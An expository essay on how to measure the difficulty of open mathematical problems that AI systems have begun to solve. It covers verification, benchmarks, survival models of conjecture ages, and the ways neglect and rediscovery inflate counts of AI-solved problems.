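# Measuring the difficulty of the research problems used to track AI progress

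## What does it mean for an open problem to be hard?

An open problem is a precisely stated question with no known published answer. Many are conjectures, which are statements that someone has proposed as true but nobody has proved or disproved. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems began to settle open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and forecasters use the results to judge how fast the systems are improving. To do this, they need to know how hard the problems were, because a growing count of solutions could mean that newer systems solve harder problems or that people are using the same systems on more of the easy ones.

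A problem may be called open because no published answer is known, even though one exists, and then the only difficulty left is finding the right paper. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the many questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that 111 of them changed status from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, though some had been solved years earlier. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, two mathematicians, Sawhney and Mark Sellke, found nine more lost solutions by prompting ChatGPT to look for them.

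### Checking a solution

Mathematicians traditionally rely on referees, specialists who read a written proof and look for gaps. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes how this worked in the second round of First Proof, a project that gives AI systems research questions whose answers the contributors know but have never posted online. Thirty referees read 39 AI-written submissions, with two or three assigned to each. They could judge novelty and exposition as well as correctness, and could ask for revisions where a mechanical check would reject the proof. But people must repeat this work for every new AI system.

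A verifier is a program that checks whether a proposed solution meets a problem's conditions. It suits problems whose answer is an object that is hard to find but quick to test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which launched a collection of such problems, includes the problem of finding a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular group of symmetries, called M23. A computer can test a candidate quickly, but nobody knows how to find one that works. Other problems require a construction that works for every whole number. No program can try them all, so the verifier runs the submitted algorithm on large numbers for which nobody has a construction. Passing is strong evidence but not proof. A verifier can confirm that an object works, but not that no such object exists. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that probably between 10% and 40% of its problems have no solution in the required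 form.

Lean is a computer language in which people and AI systems can write proofs, and its core program, the kernel, checks every step. The proofs build on definitions and theorems in a shared library called Mathlib. In the trials that Adamczewski and Bloom ran, a further program confirmed that each submission proved exactly the stated conjecture or its negation, and assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. An accepted proof settles the formal statement, but that statement may differ from the original conjecture if someone translated it into Lean badly. A solver may also find a correct argument but be unable to write it in Lean, especially where Mathlib lacks the background theorems, so a score on Lean problems reflects both mathematical ability and skill at formalization. Machine checking has nonetheless spread quickly. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) lists 110 research questions that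 remained open into 2026 and now have a solution, and 85 of them have an independently checked Lean proof or an exact certificate, such as a counterexample that a computer can recompute.

Some researchers use AI models to grade attempts instead. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) used four models to assess attempts at 82 unsolved problems in mathematics and theoretical physics. The best score was 14.0%, but this reflects success as judged by the models, and without reference answers it is hard to tell how accurate those judgments were.

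### From exams to open problems

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Most early benchmarks were exams with known answers that a program could mark. These exams became less useful as AI systems' scores rose. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of the hardest questions that specialists could devise, on which the top score rose from 9.1% to 26.6% within weeks of its release. Known answers can also leak into a model's training text, and the model may then simply repeat them. Open problems mostly avoid this, at least until someone publishes a solution. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) treats that as a secondary advantage and says the main reason to use open problems is to learn whether AI can advance the frontier of a research field.

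Trials on open problems usually cap the resources each attempt may use. Most trials test language models, which read and write text in tokens (words or pieces of words). Companies charge by the token, so the cap may be a sum of money or a number of tokens. Epoch AI allows a million output tokens per attempt.

The move away from exams gave up something that exam designers take for granted, namely a measured difficulty for each question. They get it by trying the questions on real test-takers. For the US medical licensing exam, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, report, more than 300 medical students answered each item. One standard way to turn such answers into numbers is the Rasch model, which gives each person an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $\beta$, and sets the chance of a correct answer at

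$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

A person whose ability equals the question's difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. The statistician then looks for the values of $\theta$ and $\beta$ that best fit the record of right and wrong answers. For an open problem, the record holds only failures, so the fit keeps improving however large $\beta$ gets. If enough able people tried the problem, we can conclude that it is not easy, but we cannot tell how hard it is. Often nobody knows how many people tried, because mathematicians seldom publish failed attempts. Public evidence about AI has the same gap because, as the mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), "successes are announced and failures are not".

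### Difficulty, notability, novelty and neglect

When OpenAI announced ten AI-found results in August 2026, it said the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade (Willison, 2026). That does not show the problems were hard, because a decade without progress could mean that strong mathematicians had tried and failed or that nobody had worked on them.

Descriptions like this one involve four properties. Difficulty is what it takes to find a solution. Notability is how much mathematicians would care about having it. Novelty describes the method, and is high when the solution needs an idea that is not in the literature. Neglect means that few people, or none, made a serious attempt at the problem.

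Two invented problems show how much a problem's difficulty can differ from its notability. Suppose a mathematician draws a jagged shape made of sixty unit squares and asks whether copies of it can cover the plane without gaps. Every short argument fails, and a specialist would need five years to find the answer. This problem is hard but not notable, because almost nobody except the person who drew the shape would care about it. Now suppose that hundreds of papers in number theory use two quantities, and someone asks whether the two are always equal. They are, and the proof takes half a page, given a theorem that crystallographers published in the 1960s and number theorists never read. That problem is notable, but it is easy for anyone who happens to know the theorem.

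Notability and difficulty are harder to separate in real cases. In 2025 Ernest Ryu, a mathematician then at the University of California, Los Angeles, used ChatGPT to prove that an optimization method of Yurii Nesterov's converges, a question open since 1983. He rated the result as good enough for a top optimization journal, and he told Quanta Magazine (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*) that he knew ten people who would very much appreciate a solution. Both remarks concern notability. The evidence on difficulty is that Ryu, an expert who had attempted the problem before, spent about 12 hours over three days on a simplified version and a few more days on the full one, checking the model's steps as he went.

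Novelty is harder to define. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Erdős's famous claim about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Bloom, in commentary for Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, credits the counterexample with bringing deep results from class field theory, a branch of number theory, into combinatorics. The ingredients already existed, but the combination was unexpected. Whether that counts as a new technique depends on where one draws the line between applying a well-known technique and developing a new one. In an interview with Epoch AI, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, described the two as lying on a continuum and suggested that a new technique is arguably a hundred different things put together in some way. Adamczewski and Bloom also warn that even famously difficult problems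 may have unoriginal solutions, requiring only a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed.

The clearest evidence on neglect comes from two trials that used similar software. Adamczewski took 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a reference work that anyone can propose additions to, and had language models try to prove or disprove them in Lean. With $50 to spend on each conjecture, the best system, Claude Opus 4.8, resolved 147, or 30%. For 47% of the conjectures, the entry on the underlying sequence lists no links or references. Adamczewski and Bloom then ran the same kind of trial on 68 conjectures that Bloom had picked from the Erdős collection as the most interesting and apparently difficult. Mathematicians had studied most of them for decades. With $300 to spend on each problem, GPT-6 Astra, a newer system, resolved 3%, and the four other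 systems resolved none.

Every conjecture in both trials was open and had a statement in Lean, so a forecaster can infer very little from open status alone about how an AI system will fare. Neglect probably does not explain the whole gap between the trials. Integer-sequence conjectures involve simple objects, whereas an argument about an Erdős problem may need theorems that Mathlib lacks and that the model would have to rebuild. Some of the conjectures nobody has tried may also be very hard, but without attempts there is no evidence either way.

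### Hard for whom?

The crystallographers' theorem in the invented example made a problem easy for one group and hard for another. Difficulty depends on the solver's knowledge, tools and time. It can be defined by the chance that a particular solver, with given knowledge and tools, finds a correct solution within a fixed budget. The lower the chance, the harder the problem is for that solver. A different solver may find a different problem harder, and the order can change even for the same solver when the budget grows. A problem that needs a month of systematic searching is almost impossible to solve in an hour and almost certain to be solved in two months, while one that depends on a lucky analogy may have a modest chance of being solved in either case.

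How hard a problem is depends partly on what the solver already knows, as a thought experiment by the mathematician Peter Sarnak illustrates. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a test that would give a theorem-proving system the Ramanujan conjecture in elementary terms, with no other theory or data, and see whether it can settle the question. Pierre Deligne proved the conjecture in 1974 using advanced tools from algebraic geometry. A system that can look up Deligne's work only has to read it, while a system given the same problem without that work would have to find its own way to a proof.

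A problem's difficulty also depends on the tools available. Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that certain equations involving sums of powers have no solutions. Noam Elkies refuted the fourth-power case in 1988 with a clever computer search, which nobody could have run a century earlier. Even mathematicians working today with the same literature and computers differ in which problems they find harder. Litt told Epoch AI that some mathematicians are far better than he is overall but probably could not prove certain of his theorems in the same amount of time, because they approach mathematics differently.

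Difficulty for people and difficulty for AI are then two quantities, and how closely they agree is an empirical question. On exams they agree only loosely. Li and colleagues ranked exam items by how hard they were for 21 language models, based on the models' right and wrong answers, and compared that ranking with the one from human test-takers. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, ranged from 0.13 on the medical exam to 0.39 on SAT mathematics. Of the third of medical items that people found hardest, 70% were answered correctly by over 90% of the models. The reverse was rare. On every exam, at most 1.3% of the items that people found easiest were answered wrongly by more than half of the models.

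Those correlations probably overstate the disagreement. Nearly all the models were right on three quarters of the medical items, which leaves little variation for ranking those items by difficulty. Still, there are signs that models share their own order of difficulty. On a set of word puzzles, *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with human solvers about which puzzles were hard, although the two comparisons used different units of measurement.

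Research mathematics is very different from exam items and word puzzles, but a mismatch between what people and AI find hard would matter more there. Every open problem is one that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve or have passed over. If the order of difficulty differs for people and AI, some of these problems are hard for people but fairly easy for AI, and AI systems will tend to solve those first. A run of solutions to problems that had defeated mathematicians could then reflect this difference more than AI's progress on problems that are hard for both. Epoch AI raises a similar concern about its own collection, since AI may turn out to be especially well suited to problems whose answers a program can check.

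### Four tests for a measure

A measure of difficulty that could support claims about progress has to meet four conditions:

1. It tracks difficulty, and does not mainly track notability, novelty, neglect or something else that happens to accompany difficulty.
2. It gives similar results when someone repeats it, whether that means asking a second expert or running a system again.
3. Someone can fix its value before anyone knows the solution.
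4. It is comparable across problems and years, so that the same value means the same thing in topology as in graph theory, and in 2026 as in 1990.

The third condition guards against hindsight. Litt thinks the best way to judge difficulty may be to look at the structure of the finished proof, but also sees a danger in this, because people watch a model produce a proof and then decide that the problem "wasn't that hard". They could keep raising the standard for a hard problem this way indefinitely. Yet Bloom notes that mathematicians have misjudged difficulty in advance many times, often learning this only when someone found a surprisingly simple proof. The first and third conditions therefore conflict, because much of the information about what a problem required becomes available only with its solution.

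Repeatability is easier to achieve, so it is easy to overrate. Two people who count the words in a conjecture's statement will get the same number, but that number is useless as a measure of difficulty. The fourth condition is probably the hardest to meet because solvers change over time. A question that was out of reach in 1970 may now be routine for a graduate student with a laptop, and a scale that ignores this will mix the difficulty of problems with the progress of mathematics.

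The simplest candidate for a measure of difficulty is whether a problem is open. Dan Romik, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, calls open status a "strong, honest signal" of difficulty in his commentary for Epoch AI. That is a fair description of the problems he is writing about, which specialists had seriously attempted. The signal is weaker when nobody can confirm such attempts, as with the integer-sequence conjectures. Anyone can record that a problem is open before an AI system tries it, and two people who check will agree, apart from the occasional overlooked solution. But all open problems have the same status, so it cannot be used to rank them. Of the quantities that could, the easiest to look up is the number of years since someone first asked the question.

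## Does the age of a conjecture measure its difficulty?

Hindsight cannot change a problem's age, and people already use age to describe what AI has achieved. Herbst (2026), in *167 Years, Then a Week*, wrote that AI had answered, or claimed to answer, "twenty-six thousand years of waiting" in nineteen months. Anyone who measures achievement this way assumes that a problem open for a century is harder than one open for five years. Whether that is true depends on how much of the difference in waiting times comes from difficulty rather than from luck, neglect and the number of people working on each problem.

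A conjecture's age can be uncertain. The P versus NP problem is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Stephen Cook stated it precisely in 1971, but Kurt Gödel had described the idea in a letter to John von Neumann in 1956. Lipton (2019), in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, a blog post written with Ken Regan, tries both dates as the starting point. The date of resolution can also be unclear. Solutions to some Erdős problems went unnoticed for years, so using the date their status changed on Bloom's website would overstate the time-to-proof, the number of years between the first statement of a conjecture and its proof or disproof.

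### Problems that are still open

Averaging the time to proof of solved conjectures underestimates how long conjectures last, because the slowest ones are still open and so are left out of the average. Statisticians call the data on an open problem censored, because we know the problem has lasted at least a certain time but not how much longer it will last.

Suppose a list contains five conjectures. Mathematicians solved three of them, after 20, 50 and 100 years. The other two are still open after 30 and 80 years. The solved ones took 57 years on average, but that average excludes the combined 110 years that the other two have been open.

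The Kaplan–Meier method uses those years to estimate the survival function, the share of conjectures still unsolved a given time after being posed. For each age at which a conjecture was solved, the method takes only the conjectures that reached that age unsolved, calculates the fraction that remained unsolved beyond it, and multiplies the current estimate by that fraction.

| Age in years | Conjectures that reached this age unsolved | What happened | Estimated share still unsolved |
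|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | one solution | 4/5 = 80% |
| 30 | 4 | one open conjecture leaves the record | 80% |
| 50 | 3 | one solution | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |
| 80 | 2 | one open conjecture leaves the record | 53% |
| 100 | 1 | one solution | 0% |

The conjecture that is still open at age 30 counts as a survivor at age 20 and then drops out of the estimate, since nobody knows when, or if, it will be solved. The estimate reaches zero at 100 years only because the longest-open conjecture in the list was solved at that age. That drop to zero depends on a single conjecture, so it is weak evidence that no conjecture stays open longer.

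A second approach assumes a shape for the curve. The hazard rate is the chance per year that someone solves a problem that is still open. If it is a constant $k$, the survival function is

$$S(t) = e^{-kt}$$

and the average wait is $1/k$. A conjecture solved at age $t$ contributes $ke^{-kt}$ to the likelihood of the data, and one that is open at age $t$ contributes $e^{-kt}$. The five ages add up to 280 years, so the likelihood of the whole list is $k^3e^{-280k}$. This is largest at $k = 3/280$, or about 0.011 a year. The average wait is then 93 years, far above the 57 that the solved conjectures gave on their own.

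### Three studies of waiting times

In December 2010, Arbesman and Courtland forecast in *New Scientist* when someone would settle P versus NP. They used 18 solved mathematical problems to build an approximate distribution of waiting times, and put the chance of a solution by 2024 at roughly 50%. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) describes the dispute that followed. One reader objected that the sample contained only solved problems. A published letter objected that the method treats mathematics as unchanging, when there are now many more mathematicians and they have better tools.

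Hisano and Sornette tried to do better with more data, starting from Wikipedia's list of about 160 conjectures and looking for the original source of each. They could not date 16, which left 144, of which 60 were solved and 84 were still open in January 2012. They compared this list with artificial ones, in which the rate of new conjectures grew by 2% a year and each conjecture had a random waiting time before it was solved. They left out waits shorter than 20 years, hoping to reduce the effect of conjectures missing from Wikipedia. A constant hazard of 0.01 a year fitted about as well as three more complicated distributions. They had too few conjectures to tell the four apart, and preferred the constant hazard because it was the simplest.

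Hisano and Sornette (2013) found too little data, and too much change in mathematics over the period, to draw a meaningful conclusion about the true distribution. They published the work in *The Mathematical Intelligencer* under a new title, *Challenges to the Assessment of Time-to-Proof of Mathematical Conjectures*.

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, ran a third study because the time taken to solve mathematical problems might help forecast progress on open theoretical problems in AI. Its researchers collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. Bergal (2020), in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, reports a Kaplan–Meier curve that closely follows an exponential with a half-life of 117 years, meaning half the conjectures are still open at that age. The last point on the curve, at 750 years, was zero, as in the five-conjecture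 example. The fit used logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers left that point out.

The two larger studies report different measures, a rate and a half-life, which can be converted to the same scale. If the hazard is constant, the half-life is the average wait multiplied by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Hisano and Sornette's rate implies an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of 69 years. The AI Impacts half-life implies an average wait of 169 years and a hazard of about 0.006 a year. Both studies drew on Wikipedia, but the AI Impacts average is 69% higher. The choice of conjectures and the fitting method probably explain much of the gap. For example, an ordinary exponential fit in a spreadsheet gives every point on the curve equal weight, including points at great ages that are based on very few conjectures.

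Even the lower half-life is about twice what solved conjectures alone would suggest. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists the dates of 61 conjectures proved since 1960, and the median time from conjecture to proof is 33 years.

### If every conjecture had the same hazard

A constant hazard has an awkward consequence for anyone who wants to use age as a measure of difficulty. Under this model, the chance that a conjecture of age $t$ survives another $s$ years is

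$$\frac{S(t+s)}{S(t)} = \frac{e^{-k(t+s)}}{e^{-kt}} = e^{-ks}$$

and the age $t$ has disappeared. With a hazard of 0.01, a conjecture from last year has a 9.5% chance of a solution in the next decade, and so does one from the seventeenth century. Fermat's Last Theorem, which waited from 1637 to 1994, would be no harder than the others. About 3% of conjectures would wait that long by luck alone.

Luck would also produce large differences between ordinary conjectures. If two conjectures have the same constant hazard, there is a two-in-three chance that one will take at least twice as long to solve as the other, and an 18% chance that it will take at least ten times as long. If one is twice as hard, meaning that its hazard is half the other's, it will still be solved first one time in three. Comparing the ages of two conjectures is therefore poor evidence of which is harder, even if equally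 many people worked on both throughout.

### If hazards differ

Conjectures probably don't all have the same hazard, so a conjecture's age is evidence of its difficulty. Easy problems tend to be solved early, so the old ones that remain are disproportionately hard. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, compares this with radioactive atoms. An atom of a known isotope does not become more or less likely to decay as it ages. But if we do not know the isotope, each year without a decay raises our estimate of the atom's stability, even though the atom has not changed.

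To put numbers on this, suppose that hazards vary between conjectures according to a Gamma distribution with shape $a$ and rate $b$. The shape controls how unequal the problems are, with a smaller $a$ meaning more inequality, and the average hazard is $a/b$. The density of a hazard $k$ is proportional to $k^{a-1}e^{-bk}$. The chance that a conjecture with this hazard is still open after $t$ years is $e^{-kt}$. Bayes' rule multiplies the two, which gives

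$$k^{a-1}e^{-(b+t)k}$$

This is another Gamma distribution, with the same shape and with rate $b+t$. The expected hazard of a conjecture that is still open after $t$ years is therefore

$$\frac{a}{b+t}$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 100$ years, a new conjecture has an expected hazard of 0.01 a year. If it is still open after 100 years, the expected hazard falls to 0.005, and after 300 years to 0.0025. The chance of a solution within the next decade falls from 9.1% to 4.8% and then to 2.4%.

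How much can be inferred from a conjecture's age depends on how widely the problems varied in difficulty to begin with. With $a = 10$ and $b = 1{,}000$, the average hazard is again 0.01, but the problems are much more alike, so a century without a solution lowers the expected hazard only to 0.0091. Interpreting a conjecture's age therefore requires knowing how widely difficulty varies, which is part of what age was supposed to measure.

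Age also leaves a wide range of possible hazards for any single conjecture. In the first example, after 100 years, the middle 90% of the distribution runs from about 0.0003 to 0.015 a year, nearly a sixtyfold range. With more time, the whole distribution shifts towards lower hazards, but the ratio between the ends of this range stays the same because it depends only on $a$. Age can therefore support a claim about a large group, such as that century-old conjectures are on average harder than new ones, but it leaves the difficulty of any one conjecture almost undetermined.

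Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that can be used to forecast from age alone. If something has failed to happen in $n$ trials, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it happens in the next trial is $1/(n+2)$. Treating each year as a trial gives the expected hazard above with $a = 1$ and $b = 2$. Sempere (2023), in *Measure is unceasing*, set up a test of the rule on 206 open conjectures from Wikipedia. Using only their ages, he forecast with 90% confidence that mathematicians would solve 6 to 16 of them within three years, 11 to 24 within five, and 23 to 40 within ten.

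With a constant hazard of 0.01, we would expect about 6, 10 and 20 solutions over the same periods, at or below the bottom of each of Sempere's ranges. The difference comes from the younger conjectures. Laplace's rule gives a 20-year-old conjecture a 4.5% chance of being solved in the coming year, and a new one a 50% chance. Sempere recognized that 50% may be far too high, and suggested treating each conjecture as if it had already survived some extra years, which amounts to choosing a larger $b$.

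### The forecast for P versus NP

Hisano and Sornette closed their paper with a forecast of their own, a 41% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. They wrote that it combined the rate of 0.01 with the growth in the number of mathematicians. The rate alone gives the same number if the clock starts in 1971, 53 years before 2024:

$$1 - e^{-0.01 \times 53} = 1 - e^{-0.53} \approx 0.41$$

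But this is the chance as it would have looked in 1971. By January 2012 the problem had already survived 41 years, and a forecast made then should take that into account. Under a constant hazard, only the 12 years still to come matter:

$$1 - e^{-0.01 \times 12} = 1 - e^{-0.12} \approx 0.11$$

This 11% figure is recalculated from Hisano and Sornette's rate, and they do not give it themselves. It is the better answer to the question they asked, and it does not depend on the start date chosen for the problem. Moving that date back to Gödel's 1956 letter would raise the 41% to 49% but leave the 11% unchanged.

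P versus NP was still open in 2026, when Lance Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) that he expected no proof in his lifetime, by people or machines. This doesn't refute either figure, because a 41% chance of a solution leaves a 59% chance that the problem stays open, and an 11% chance leaves 89%. Both figures follow from the same rate and differ only in the year from which the forecast starts. Testing that rate would take many conjectures. The outcome is also only weak evidence against Arbesman and Courtland's figure of 50%, which made either outcome equally likely.

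Lipton and Regan tried to forecast when P versus NP would be solved using its age and no data on other conjectures. If you come across something at a random moment in its life, there is an even chance that the moment falls in the middle half of that life. The time remaining is then between a third and three times its present age. Counting from 1956, P versus NP was 63 years old in 2019, so the method gives an even chance of a solution between 2040 and 2208. A constant hazard of 0.01 per year gives a fairly similar range for the middle half of the possibilities, about 2048 to 2158.

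Lipton and Regan point out that, for problems at least 87 years old, the age-based method gives a higher chance of surviving another third of their age than the constant hazard does. For a 200-year-old conjecture, the chance of surviving another 67 years is 75% by the age-based method and 51% by the constant hazard. They conclude that at least one line of reasoning must be wrong. Unequal hazards can explain part of the conflict, because harder problems accumulate among the old ones and a constant hazard ignores this. The weak point of the age-based method is its assumption that people encounter a problem at a random time in its life, when specialists hear about problems in their field while the problems are new. Regan learned of P versus NP in 1979, eight years after Cook's paper, and by this reasoning should have been 75% confident of a solution by 2003. Ord adds that this kind of argument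 depends on knowing nothing else, and that data on how long similar things last should change the estimate.

### Which conjectures people remember

Wikipedia's list of conjectures favors those that stayed open for a long time, because people are more likely to remember them. Most questions that someone settles within a year or two never get a name, so the list leaves them out. Hisano and Sornette suspected that their list also badly undercounts conjectures that lasted from a few years to a few decades. Including the missing conjectures would shorten the typical time to a solution.

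Other kinds of forgetting have the opposite effect. Bergal suggests that old conjectures are more likely to be remembered if someone eventually solved them. An obscure question from 1850 that is still open has probably been forgotten, while a similar one that led to a theorem may be remembered by the name of whoever proved it. Counting the forgotten open questions would lengthen the typical wait for a proof. Nobody has measured either effect, so it is unclear whether the published half-lives are too long or too short.

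Sempere's list also depends heavily on how he compiled it. He left out conjectures without a full Wikipedia page or a long enough section on another page, skipped many conjectures about prime numbers, and used the oldest version when several were equivalent. These were sensible ways to make the dating possible, but they make the sample even less like the problems in recent AI trials, many of which come from collections such as the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. A half-life for famous conjectures may have very little to do with how long a question stays open when only its author has considered it.

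The growth of mathematics also distorts the record. Hisano and Sornette found that the number of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year, close to the growth rate of the world's population. At that rate, mathematicians posed only 14% as many conjectures per year a century ago as they do today. Very long waits are rare in the data partly because few conjectures are old enough to have had one, so a simple count of waiting times would overstate how quickly conjectures are solved.

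### Counting effort instead of years

Measuring a problem's age in years also gives a year in 1870, when few people did research in mathematics, the same weight as a year in 2010. One remedy is to count person-years of effort, so that ten people working on a problem for a year add ten. In the model above, the total effort $E$ that people have put into the problem then replaces its age $t$, and the expected hazard per person-year becomes $a/(b+E)$.

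Accounting for growth in the number of mathematicians can greatly change how two problems compare. Suppose that this number grows by 2% a year and that each open problem receives a fixed share of mathematicians' time. In 2012, a conjecture from 1850 was 2.6 times as old as one from 1950. Under these assumptions, it had withstood only about 35% more effort, because few mathematicians were working during its extra century and half of all the effort ever spent on mathematics fell in the previous 35 years.

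Differences between problems of the same age can be far larger. Imagine two conjectures from 1940. Forty specialists have each spent ten years on the first, a total of 400 person-years. The second appeared in the last paragraph of a paper, and only one student has worked on it, for six months. With $a = 1$ and $b = 100$ person-years, the expected hazard of the first has fallen from 0.01 to 0.002 per person-year, while that of the second is still almost exactly 0.01, so there is evidence of difficulty only for the first.

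Growth in effort can even make very unequal problems look equally hard. As more mathematicians work on conjectures, each conjecture becomes more likely to be solved in a given year, but the easy ones tend to be solved first, which lowers the average chance for those that remain. These effects can offset each other. *Human life is unlimited* (2018), a post on a statistics blog, suggests something similar about extreme old age, when the yearly risk of death appears to be roughly constant. Each person grows weaker, which should raise the risk, but the survivors are increasingly the strong ones, which lowers it, and the two trends may roughly cancel.

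The cancellation can be exact. Take a group of conjectures from the same year, and measure effort in units of what each received in its first year. If effort grows by 2% a year and hazards per unit of effort follow a Gamma distribution with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 50$, the average yearly hazard among the survivors is

$$\frac{0.5\,e^{0.02t}}{50 + 50\,(e^{0.02t} - 1)} = 0.01$$

at every age. This is the rate that Hisano and Sornette found, yet the problems in this group are far from alike. The hazards of the easiest quarter are at least 13 times those of the hardest quarter. A constant hazard in the data is therefore weak evidence that conjectures are equally hard, or that age reveals nothing about them.

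It is unclear whether mathematicians have become faster at solving conjectures. Kang and colleagues averaged the time from conjecture to proof for their 61 proved conjectures, grouped by year of proof, and found no significant trend since 1960, although the number of scientific publications grew exponentially. They interpret this as a sign that knowledge grows steadily rather than explosively. But the extra effort may have gone to other problems, or the remaining conjectures may be harder because the easy ones were solved first. The study cannot separate these explanations, partly because it leaves out conjectures that are still open or were disproved.

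Effort would be a better measure than age, but mathematicians rarely record the hours they spend on a conjecture. The number of attempts or papers could serve as a rough substitute. It is also unclear which work to count, because many problems are solved only after other people develop a theory for their own reasons, and nobody would have logged those years as work on the problem. Ivan Gusev, a reader of Lipton's post, commented that the chance of a solution probably jumps when a new tool appears and fades as people exhaust its uses.

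### After the burst of AI solutions

In 2026, AI became a new tool for a large part of mathematics at once. On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, with the help of internal Claude models.

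The October release contains full solutions to about 6% of the 4,000 problems. At the historical hazard of 0.01 a year, solving that share would take about six years. This comparison is rough, because the 4,000 problems are not a sample of Wikipedia's conjectures and the release date does not show how long the work took. But a model fitted to the years before 2012 or 2020 would not have predicted anything like this release.

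Refitting the curve with the new solutions included would not fix the model, because a survival curve arranges solutions by the age of the problem, not by the date it was solved. AI solved problems of many ages in the same few months, so the new solutions would be scattered along the whole curve and make it steeper throughout. Conjectures would appear to have always been somewhat easier to solve, when in fact the hazard changed abruptly in one year. A better model would use separate hazards for the years before and after the change, but the later hazard would be estimated from very little data and would keep changing as companies release new systems. Sempere's forecast has the same problem. His five-year period ends in early 2028, and if the count then exceeds 24, the excess may reflect AI rather than a fault in Laplace's rule.

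Extrapolating the pace of the burst would probably also be wrong, because a burst removes the easier problems first. Take the mixture with $a = 1$ and $b = 100$ person-years, and suppose that AI applies the equivalent of 100 person-years to every problem in a collection. It would solve half of them. Another 100 person-years on each remaining problem would solve only a third of those, and 100 more would solve a quarter of what is left. The share solved drops even though the system is as capable as before. The remaining problems have also gained more evidence of difficulty in a few weeks than they might have in decades of neglect, although they are hardly any older.

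The ages of the solved problems add little evidence about their difficulty. If a system solved problems without regard to their age, the average age of its solved problems would match that of the problems it attempted, and a total such as Herbst's twenty-six thousand years would grow with the number of solutions. Old problems can also be easy for AI. For example, an AI system cheaply disproved a conjecture from 1931. To learn whether age predicts difficulty for AI, one would have to give the same system old and new problems under the same budget and compare the solve rates, counting failures. Matching the problems by how much work people had already put into them would also help.

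## Do attention, fame and prizes show how hard a problem is?

Even when nobody records how long mathematicians work on a problem, there are other signs of their attention. Papers mention the problem, specialists regard it as famous, and occasionally someone offers money for a solution. If these signs track effort, they could help separate problems that have withstood serious attempts from those that nobody has seriously tried. Some of the neglected problems may already have been solved.

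### Open on the list, solved in the library

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes using Google DeepMind's Gemini model to go through 700 conjectures that Bloom's website listed as open. The system wrote proofs in ordinary mathematical language and checked them itself, which left 212 candidates for mathematicians to judge. They found 63 correct, but only 13 of those settled the question in a meaningful sense. Eight of the 13 problems already had a solution in the literature. The solutions to the other five seemed to be new.

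The number of new solutions has since fallen. A week after first posting the paper, the team reclassified its answer to problem 935 as an independent rediscovery, lowering the count to five. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), which appeared in November, puts it at four. Such corrections mostly lower the count, because later searches can turn up older proofs. The team also warns of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training text without any sign that it has done so.

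Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty". That is a reasonable description of the 13, but it can't be extended to the other 687, since a system that tries everything on a list will tend to succeed first on whatever is easy or already solved. For the same reason, eight out of 13 is a poor estimate of how many "open" labels are wrong. 13 out of 700 is also not a success rate for proofs because, as *From Solvers to Research* points out, the 13 include both new solutions and existing ones that were found, and the 700 are all the problems labelled "open", which nobody had checked one by one.

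Problems in this collection are often mislabelled as open because Erdős scattered his questions across many sources. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sawhney and Sellke list the lost solutions they found and ten more problems on which the literature held noteworthy partial progress. They add that mathematicians have wasted a fair amount of effort on problems that were already solved, so even a record of serious attempts does not guarantee that a problem is open. The most embarrassing case is probably problem 397, which, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, appeared in 2012 on China's team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

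*From Solvers to Research* also sorts the records of AI activity on Erdős problems by what was in the literature. In about 60 entries, the AI worked without significant human help and nobody has identified comparable earlier work. In about 25 more, the AI also worked without significant human help, but comparable earlier work was found afterwards. Earlier work therefore turned up in roughly three out of ten cases that had seemed to have no precedent, and that share could grow if more is found.

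### The long tail

Tao started a wiki page that tracks AI contributions to the Erdős problems, and he warns there that many of the problems have received little study. An AI system may solve one of these with standard methods. Other Erdős problems are central and extremely hard, and it usually takes a specialist who knows the literature to tell the two kinds apart.

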